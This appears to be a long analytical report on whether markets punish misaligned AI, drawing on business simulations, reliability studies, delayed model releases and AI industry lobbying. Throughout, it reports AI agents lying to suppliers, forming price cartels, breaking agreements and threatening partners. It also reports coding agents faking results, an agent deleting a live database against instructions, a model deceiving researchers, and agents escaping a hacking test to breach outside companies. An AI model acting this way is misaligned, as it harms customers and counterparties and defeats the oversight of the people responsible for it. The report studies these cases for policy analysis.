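According to Andon Labs' June 2026 report, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics, but Claude Fable 5 used them again. It falsely told a supplier that a rival had offered a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could control the competitor's prices. When it played Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

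Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* notes that Fable 5 underperformed, so its behaviour didn't make it especially successful. But a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a record profit of $11,182 while behaving dishonestly. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and then immediately undercut them. The article says Opus 5 went further by breaking 11 agreements, lying to suppliers about better offers, putting threats in business emails and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

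These tactics would hurt different people. Ignoring refund requests hurts the machine's customers, who might stop using it. Lying about a rival offer hurts the supplier, who may never find out, so it would probably go unpunished. Secretly undercutting a price-fixing agreement deceives competitors but gives customers lower prices, so the market might reward it.

The agent may or may not be misaligned with its owner, depending on what the owner wants. If the owner wants as much profit as possible and doesn't ask how the agent makes it, the agent may be doing exactly what they want. An owner who would never knowingly join a cartel is not getting what they want and risks prosecution, but would see the same healthy profits in their accounts.

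The scores also don't show how much of the profit came from cheating. Opus 5 may have made more money because it was better at choosing stock and setting prices. To find out, somebody would have to compare runs of the same model with and without an effective ban on dishonest tactics. Fable 5's poor result shows that dishonesty doesn't guarantee success.

### From simulations to real markets

A simulation can show that a model can and will use a tactic, and that the tactic is profitable under the simulation's rules. Researchers can run it many times and change one thing at a time, which they could hardly do with real shops. They can also discover dangerous behavior before anyone loses money.

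These simulations can't show how real customers, competitors and courts would respond. The vending machine simulation covers only one year, and a competition authority would normally take longer than that to finish an investigation. The audiences in Moloch's Bargain made each choice once and never found out whether they had chosen well. According to Retail Systems, the models in the Opus 5 test also knew they were in a simulation, so they might have treated it as a game. They might behave more honestly in a real business, or worse if people watched them less closely.

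AIs running real shops have caused more ordinary trouble. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an AI run a small shop. It could find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that it lost money at first because its mistakes added up and people exploited its discounts. Business improved in the second phase, after the companies introduced a newer model, instructions, tools and roles all at once. In this case the owner could see the losses in the accounts and had good reason to fix the problem.

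### What markets correct, tolerate and reward

The market is good at correcting faults that quickly hurt the paying customer. A coding model that obviously fakes its results will lose customers to one that doesn't, and developers have worked to reduce such cheating. An episode of extreme flattery also ended within days, though more because of public embarrassment than lost sales. The developers kept selling the product in both cases.

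Customers tolerate faults that appear late, that every rival shares, or that cost less than the product saves. Most of the failures in SpecBench probably fit one of these descriptions. The need for extra testing reduces what a company will pay for a coding agent, but the company may still buy it if it writes code for a fraction of what a programmer costs.

The evidence that markets reward misalignment is strongest for mild flattery, which real people preferred in both experiments. It is weaker for deception in business, because models in the simulations won customers and profits while behaving dishonestly, but the dishonesty may not have caused much of their success. If deception is profitable in real markets, an effective law could change that by making the AI's owner pay for the harm. But as with credence goods, the law helps only when somebody can discover what the AI did.

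None of these studies tests how customers respond to a system that behaves well while it waits for a chance to seize power. Among the faults customers can see, cheating by coding agents has come closest to being unfixable, because it has persisted through several generations of models. But the more capable models in SpecBench had smaller gaps, which gives a dissatisfied customer a reason to spend more on AI.

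## Have unreliable or misbehaving models slowed adoption and releases?

Surveys of working systems, revenue figures and the list of products that developers held back give some idea of how many real companies refused to buy an AI system because it misbehaved, which simulated shops can't show. But none of these sources measures the effect of misalignment alone.

### How companies use agents they don't fully trust

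*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on AI agents that organisations already use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses that described a system in use or on trial. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Only 31 respondents explained how they checked results. Of them, 74% relied on people, and about half used another AI to judge the results, mostly alongside human checks.

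Reliability was the builders' biggest difficulty. When asked for their top priority, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

Teams coped by giving their agents less freedom. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the order of their agent's steps in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in live computer systems, but it can only write reports, and an engineer decides what to change.

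These buyers still bought agents but used them for less because they were unreliable. Among builders who had considered other ways of doing the same job, 83% preferred the agent. Several teams said that even an agent that takes minutes to respond is about ten times faster than a person, and that running it costs very little compared with paying a doctor or a senior engineer. However, the study would include few companies that tried an agent and gave up, so it can't be used to estimate how many buyers the unreliability drove away.

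Agents have since become much more capable but only slightly more dependable, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found. They tested 15 models released over about two years, up to mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and asked the models how confident they were. One of their measures is consistency, which for a single task is

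C = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. This may seem a strange way to score failure, but predictable failures are easier to manage. If an agent always gets refunds wrong and everything else right, its owner can send the refunds to a person.

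Overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the research tasks. Newer models judged their own chances of success better and broke fewer rules, but still gave different results when they repeated the same task. The researchers deliberately did not measure alignment, and warn that a consistent agent could still pursue goals its user never intended. Their results therefore describe unreliability from all causes, and misalignment is only one of them.

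They also suggest why coding assistants sell so well. A programmer usually reviews the code before it takes effect, so the assistant doesn't have to be right every time. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest could be a useful assistant, but a company might not be able to let it work unsupervised.

### What checking costs

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much human checking a medical auditing agent needs. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI services. In their test, an agent reads a patient's records and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also gives a confidence level for its answer. The hospital can then accept some answers automatically and send the others to a clinician.

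Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Models with almost the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of supervision.

Suppose a clinician charges h to do an audit, and charges the same to review the agent's answer. If the agent costs a per case and the clinician reviews a share r of the cases, the hospital saves money when

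a + rh < h

With invented prices of $50 for the clinician and $1 for the agent, an audit costs $20.60 with GPT-5.4 and $15.80 with Sonnet 5. Anthropic could charge up to $4.80 more per case before GPT-5.4 became the cheaper choice, so it has a commercial reason to make its models easier to supervise. But even GPT-5.4 would cut the hospital's bill by more than half. A hospital that wanted 95% reliability would presumably need far more reviews, which would make the agent worth less to it, perhaps nothing.

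The calculation assumes that reviewers catch the mistakes they are looking for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers who see only the finished work can't do this reliably, because agents make some errors in patterns that this kind of review misses. It also argues that thoroughly testing agents that work in many steps costs more than most companies can afford. If so, some buyers are paying for supervision that makes them overconfident, which would help sales, at least until an uncaught error did serious damage.

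### Where mistakes are expensive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, think safety slows AI adoption most where errors can do serious harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes about 50 kinds of software that make predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most use simple, decades-old statistical methods. They argue that one major reason is that it's hard to predict how a complicated model will behave outside its tests. Regulators often reinforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

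Narayanan and Kapoor give self-driving cars as another example. A program can learn chess in hours by playing millions of games against itself, but developers couldn't let cars learn by crashing, and the technology took more than two decades. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons. If they are right, unreliability holds back sales in medicine, transport and other fields where a mistake can kill someone, even if it doesn't hold back sales of chatbots.

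Their best-known example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released it in 2018. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor blame one of its inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected it.

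*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays and gave it a score of 0.63. Roughly, this means that given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, the tool would rate the first as more at risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The study is good evidence that a model can do well in tests and badly in use, but poor evidence that buyers avoid such models, because hundreds of US hospitals installed this one.

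Hospitals were slow to react even after such results appeared. Epic released a better version in 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first one, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new version. It outperformed the old one at all four health systems in the study. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis.

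Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. That makes the tool something like a credence good, even for professional buyers in a field where mistakes kill people. The case also doesn't fit well with the argument about complicated models, since the first version was a form of logistic regression, an old statistical method. And the tool wasn't misaligned in the sense used for Codex, because nobody has shown that it could have predicted sepsis better. The case does show that buyers can keep a bad product for years if they don't measure how bad it is.

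Insurers might be harder to satisfy, because one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. A company without cover has to pay for its agent's mistakes itself, which should make it more careful about what it lets the agent do. But companies could still use AI without cover, and the requests don't show that any customer cancelled a purchase.

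### Sales grew anyway

AI companies' sales have grown faster than most forecasters expected, even if unreliability has reduced them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In AI 2027, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

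The products got better over the same period. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. One of the best agents on sale therefore still fails to match a professional on almost 59% of the projects. Customers were already spending $100 billion a year several months before Fable 5.2 came out.

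Studies can find large gains in ability but little change in reliability partly because they hold different things fixed. Todd mentions a METR measure of the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. Most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Customers who can accept an 80% success rate can therefore hand over longer and longer jobs, while those who need the same job done properly every time have seen less progress.

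Unreliability may have reduced sales even though revenue was strong, because people might have used a dependable system much more. By Todd's figures, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was above the typical forecast of 4% but still a small share. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

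How easy AI companies are to restrain probably depends more on the money they earn than on the money they missed. An industry with $100 billion in annual sales still has plenty of money, even if it could have had $300 billion.

### After public failures

In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit, a company that helps people build software, deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. This is a nearly ideal test of whether misalignment drives customers away, because the failure was serious and public, and the agent had clear instructions.

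Replit's reported annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in June to $150 million in September, when investors valued it at $3 billion. The incident may have driven away some customers and slowed the company's growth, but any losses were small compared with the number of new customers. Replit also promised to automatically separate test databases from live ones. This kind of change limits the damage an agent can do without making it more obedient. Pan's interviewees took a similar approach when they restricted what their agents could access.

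Even if Replit had lost half its customers, the effect on the AI industry might have been slight. Most of those customers would probably have switched to another company's coding agent, which might well run on the same underlying model. Customers who leave one company over a failure reduce the industry's revenue only if they go back to hiring people or using ordinary software.

Rabanser and colleagues list other public failures, including a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice and an OpenAI agent that bought something without asking its user to confirm. They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. These concerns haven't led to a fall in sales. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, it too was responding to criticism rather than a loss of customers.

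In July 2025, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. The contract was worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon offered the same to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The contract shows that a spectacular public failure need not stop a government from buying, though misbehaviour may still affect state buyers in general. Officials had presumably done most of the work on the contract before the posts appeared. The $200 million was also a maximum, so the Pentagon could give most of its business to the other three companies. xAI blamed the posts on changes to Grok's code and instructions, including an instruction not to worry about offending people, so it isn't clear how far Grok was disobeying anybody. The case is therefore consistent with Nielsen's prediction that armies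 would accept a rude model but not a disobedient one. An agent that deleted a military database against orders would test that prediction much better.

### Releases that alignment problems delayed

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had a chance to reject it. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also presents this as the company's own choice. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

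Gangwar (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that during internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. It was supposed to be a major advance on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. Disobedience would have been especially bad for that kind of work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back.

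This is the clearest case so far of misalignment keeping a product off the market, but the delay was short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the replacement models, appeared on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. The cancelled model had been due to launch in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and OpenAI had released two other models the week before.

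A quick replacement could mean that the faults were easy to fix, that OpenAI trained away the signs of a deeper problem, or that GPT-6.2 was nearly finished anyway. Safety researchers would mostly want to know which explanation is right, but they can't tell from release dates alone.

Other delays had little to do with alignment. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking ability, and slowed its work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A perfectly aligned model could raise the same worry, because the danger comes from what its users might ask it to do. GPT-6 Astra went on sale about a month later, in September.

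The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents, which also broke into Modal Labs, were trying to score higher on a test of hacking skill. They were misaligned, but they had also escaped from a test that should have contained them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the attack and Astra's possible hacking ability as background to further safeguards. Axios reported that these safeguards included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning.

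OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, this time for 11 days, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its statement *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models.

Anthropic had announced temporary changes to its own pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the leading companies needed predictable limits that outsiders could verify. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company would wait at least six extra weeks, until January, to begin the main training of its next model, so that it could improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse, a separate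 problem from alignment, improved.

| What the company delayed | Main cause | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Misalignment, security and possible misuse | 2 weeks |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Security, and perhaps misalignment | 11 days |
| OpenAI's next Astra model, September 2026 | Misalignment | About 7 weeks from cancellation to the replacement's safety report |
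| Main training of Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Security and alignment, as a precaution | At least 6 weeks |

Delays like these cost little compared with the companies' revenue. A developer that postpones a new model loses only what the model would have earned beyond the old one. In a hypothetical case where a company earned $50 billion a year and a new model would have raised that by 10%, a seven-week delay would cost about $670 million, or a little over 1% of a year's sales. The delays may not have improved safety much either. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

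Still, these are real examples of restraint, and none of them came from weak sales. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the year when their revenue was growing fastest, because their own staff or outsiders had seen something alarming, or because the companies wanted time to prepare. A rich company can afford a seven-week delay more easily than one that may soon run out of money. So on this evidence, poor sales aren't necessary for voluntary limits and might make them less likely. But voluntary limits last only as long as the company wants, and they don't cover faults it hasn't found.

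### What strong sales can tell us

An example with invented numbers shows how much anyone should learn from the industry's success. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities. Alignment may be easy, it may be hard in ways that customers can see, or it may be hard in ways that stay hidden. Suppose also that the chance of strong sales is 0.9 if alignment is easy, 0.1 if it is visibly hard and 0.9 if the difficulty is hidden. After strong sales, the probability that alignment is easy is

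0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 47%

The equal starting odds cancel out. The same calculation for the other possibilities, and for weak sales, gives these results:

| How hard alignment is | Before | After strong sales | After weak sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| Visibly hard | 33% | 5% | 82% |
| Hard, but hidden | 33% | 47% | 9% |

Strong sales are good evidence against visible difficulty, but they don't help distinguish easy alignment from hidden difficulty, because sales would be the same in either case. The total chance that alignment is hard, visibly or not, therefore falls only from 67% to 53%. Someone worried mainly about hidden misalignment should be slightly more worried, because visible difficulty, one of the alternatives, is now much less likely.

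The figure of 0.1 may also be too low. Pan's study and Replit's growth suggest that customers often tolerate faults they can see, as long as checking the work takes less effort than doing it. If the chance of strong sales were 50% even when alignment is visibly hard, the three probabilities after strong sales would be about 39%, 22% and 39%. Sales would then be weaker evidence about alignment of any kind.

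Evidence from tests can help distinguish easy alignment from hidden difficulty, which sales can't. Suppose investigators catch agents deliberately concealing what they have done, and that the chance of this is 20% if alignment is easy and 60% if it is hard, whether visibly or not. Updating the table's results for strong sales on this evidence lowers the probability of easy alignment to 23% and raises visible difficulty to 8% and hidden difficulty to 69%. METR's incidents and the deception by GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence of roughly this type. People can reasonably disagree about how much more likely such behaviour is if alignment is hard, and so about how far to update on it.

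A fourth possibility is that today's models are fairly easy to align and later ones won't be. Strong sales now are just as likely in that case as they are if alignment is easy. If the four possibilities start out equally likely and the original chances of strong sales still hold, seeing strong sales lowers the probability that alignment is hard, now or later, only from 75% to 68%.

Today's sales also depend heavily on people checking the work, which may not be possible with later systems. If customers eventually buy work that no person can understand, they may become more cautious and buy less. Or they may judge the work by its results, as the investors do in Christiano's story, and spend more.

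## Does a weaker product mean a weaker lobby?

AI companies became a political force while their sales were booming, so nobody has seen them lobby during a slump. To judge whether poor sales would make them easier to restrain, we have to rely on theory, other industries, and the results of the AI industry's political spending so far.

### Where an industry's strength comes from

Money pays for lobbyists and advertisements, but somebody has to organise it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often do this better than much larger ones. Anyone who pays for a political campaign bears the cost but shares the benefit with everybody in the same position. If a campaign costs c and is worth B to the whole group, a member who gets a share s of the benefit will pay for it alone only if

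sB > c

Suppose weakening a safety rule would be worth $2 billion to each of five AI companies and would cost 250 million people $80 each. Any one of the companies would be willing to pay for a $100 million campaign to weaken the rule. The public would lose $20 billion, twice what the companies would gain together, but few people would spend even an afternoon opposing the change because each has only $80 at stake.

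Poor sales would make the rule worth less to the companies, but only an enormous drop in its value would stop them from lobbying. In this example, a single company would still pay for the whole campaign unless the rule's total value fell by more than 95%, to below $500 million.

An industry can also call on its users and workers. In March 2024, TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned. Calls flooded congressional offices, but the House passed the bill anyway. The law came into force in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it, and the app's popularity gave him an obvious reason to. This kind of political influence depends on how many people use a product, so AI companies would lose much of it if customers stayed away.

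An industry also has structural power when governments depend on it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials look after business without waiting for lobbyists to ask, because they need companies to invest. AI companies and their suppliers invest on a huge scale, much of it before the sales that are supposed to pay for it. Disappointing sales would eventually reduce that investment, but data centres already under construction would still employ builders.

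### Why a struggling industry may lobby harder

The economists Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud argue in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (2007) that governments so often protect declining industries because companies in those industries keep more of what they win by lobbying.

When an industry is growing, a government favour raises profits, which attracts new companies that compete the extra profit away. In a declining industry, returns are too low for anyone to build a new factory. The existing companies have already paid for theirs and can't get the money back, so a favour that isn't too generous raises their returns without attracting newcomers.

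Suppose $200 million of lobbying would raise an industry's profits by $1 billion. If newcomers take 90% of the gain, the existing companies keep $100 million and the lobbying isn't worth the cost. If no newcomers arrive, the existing companies keep all of it.

An AI company with bad sales would be in a similar position, since it couldn't recover what it had spent on data centres and training, and few new rivals would want to enter the market. It might therefore lobby hard for subsidies or for relief from expensive rules. But building the most capable models already costs so much that few companies can enter, so today's leaders may keep most of their political gains even in a boom. The theory also explains only how hard companies lobby, which is different from whether they succeed. A government might rescue a failing AI company and still impose strict safety rules on it.

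### Lobbying before there are profits

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. According to press reports, it was expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which could pay for AI with its advertising profits, spent about $24 million on federal lobbying of all kinds.

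OpenAI spent about $1 on lobbying for every $2,100 in sales, so it could still have afforded the same lobbying if its sales had fallen by half.

Investors can have an even stronger reason to pay. Suppose somebody owns 1% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and a proposed law would halve its value. A campaign that makes the law two percentage points less likely to pass is worth

0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $100 million

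to this one investor. Current sales don't appear in the calculation. They matter only if they change what people think the company will be worth, which could take years if investors keep believing that the next model will be the one that pays.

### Protection from lawsuits

Makers of unreliable products have a special reason to lobby, because they stand to lose more in lawsuits. Suppose two companies each sell an AI agent that does 100 million jobs a year, and every serious accident costs the company $1 million in damages. The first company's agent has a serious accident once in every 10 million jobs, and the second's once in every 100,000. Complete protection from lawsuits would save the first company $10 million a year and the second $1 billion. Even if accidents drove away nine-tenths of the second company's business, the protection would still save it $100 million a year, ten times what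 the first company would save.

A company close to bankruptcy, however, would gain less from a law blocking the largest claims, because it couldn't pay them anyway. But if insurers exclude AI from business policies, as some want to, protection from lawsuits would be worth more to companies left without cover.

Several bills would change who pays when AI causes harm. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI. The protection would apply only if developers published details of how the system works and had not been reckless. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would instead treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones.

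In April 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill to protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters, such as one that killed 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI could support it even if it considered its models reliable, since the maker of a very good product may still fear a rare disaster. Such a law would weaken one of the few commercial reasons developers have to prevent harm that customers don't notice.

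### Crypto, a lobby with few everyday users

Cryptocurrency shows how much influence an industry can have when most people have no practical use for its product. In 2023, 7% of American adults held or used cryptocurrency, and only about 1% had bought something with it, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances. The industry was also in disgrace after the collapse of FTX, an exchange whose founder went to prison for fraud.

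Crypto companies and investors responded by funding Fairshake, a network of super PACs. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. In 2024, crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million across 67 congressional seats, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). Almost a third went to the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who wanted strict rules for crypto, lost his seat.

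The network didn't need to persuade anyone to like its product. Fortune (2024) reported that its advertisements avoided mentioning crypto, and questioned whether there were many "crypto voters". Brown's defeat may have had little to do with the money, since Trump won Ohio by about 11 points. Fairshake still claimed the credit, and other politicians had reason to wonder whether it would target them next. In July 2025, Trump signed the Genius Act, which gave the industry the federal rules it wanted for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money.

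This is good evidence that an industry can be influential without being widely useful, but not that it can be influential without revenue. Coinbase, one of Fairshake's main backers, made $2.6 billion in profit in 2024, largely from people who traded crypto hoping to get richer. An AI industry with poor sales would need another source of money, such as its investors.

Crypto's success didn't last, even though its super PACs spent more in 2026. They spent $64 million trying to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The American Prospect reports that the industry also failed to win Senate support for its top legislative priority. White thinks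 much of Fairshake's power came from politicians' fear of it, and they now have less reason to fear it.

### Two AI networks

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, openly imitates Fairshake and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The group wants light regulation and a single federal framework that would override stronger state laws, including those on consumer protection and liability. Its super PACs include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

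Citation Needed counted $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs. About 93% of that came from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Leading the Future claimed more than $140 million for all its affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Those groups include a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

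The main network on the other side, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026, it mentioned the risk that powerful models could act against their users' intentions. It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic says the group can't use either donation to influence elections, although such gifts may free other money for elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the network's super PACs.

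AI companies therefore do not all lobby for the same thing. One is funding a campaign to regulate AI, and can afford to because its products sell.

### What the money bought in the primaries

The biggest fight of the year was over the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

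Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act and supported a halt to building data centres, so the attack on Bores didn't replace a supporter of AI regulation with an opponent. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, as saying that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, and $15 million of support must have helped Bores too.

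It might still have frightened other legislators, few of whom could count on $15 million to defend them. It did not deter Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. He later won a state senate race in which he made the industry's spending a campaign issue. In Illinois, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on the March primaries and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

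### The November midterms

AI groups became more cautious after the primaries. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance researchers told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs.

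Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. The competitive race it spent most on was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

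The losses don't prove that voters were punishing the AI industry. Democrats won control of Congress, and *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the result to anger about the Iran war and rising costs. Republicans whom Public First supported lost too. In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent $857,000 on a Republican who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat. Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation, spent $260,000 supporting Moskowitz.

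A widely quoted tally in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) shows that crypto and AI money backed the loser in nine of the first 12 competitive races decided. But the tally combines crypto groups with AI groups that disagree with one another, so it can't measure how well the campaign against AI regulation did.

The backlash against data centres is better evidence about AI. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose having data centres built in their own communities. Demand for AI pays for data centres, so in this case the industry's commercial success helped create its opponents. If AI had sold badly, companies would have built fewer data centres and fewer voters would have had a reason to vote against one.

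The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation of why money did so little once the public became interested. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he argues that business usually gets its way on technical subjects that voters ignore, because politicians rely on its expertise and risk nothing by agreeing with it. When voters care about a subject, politicians have more to lose. The AI industry's spending helped turn AI into a subject that voters care about.

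### The attempts to override state laws

Leading the Future's main goal is a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI themselves. Its allies have tried several routes.

| Date | Attempt | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI rules, as part of a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | The order alone can't repeal a state law |
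| March 2026 | A White House framework for a light national standard | Congress didn't pass it |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan draft bill to override some state laws for three years | The sponsors' current bill is narrower than the executive actions, and they are rewriting it |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws | Still only a proposal |

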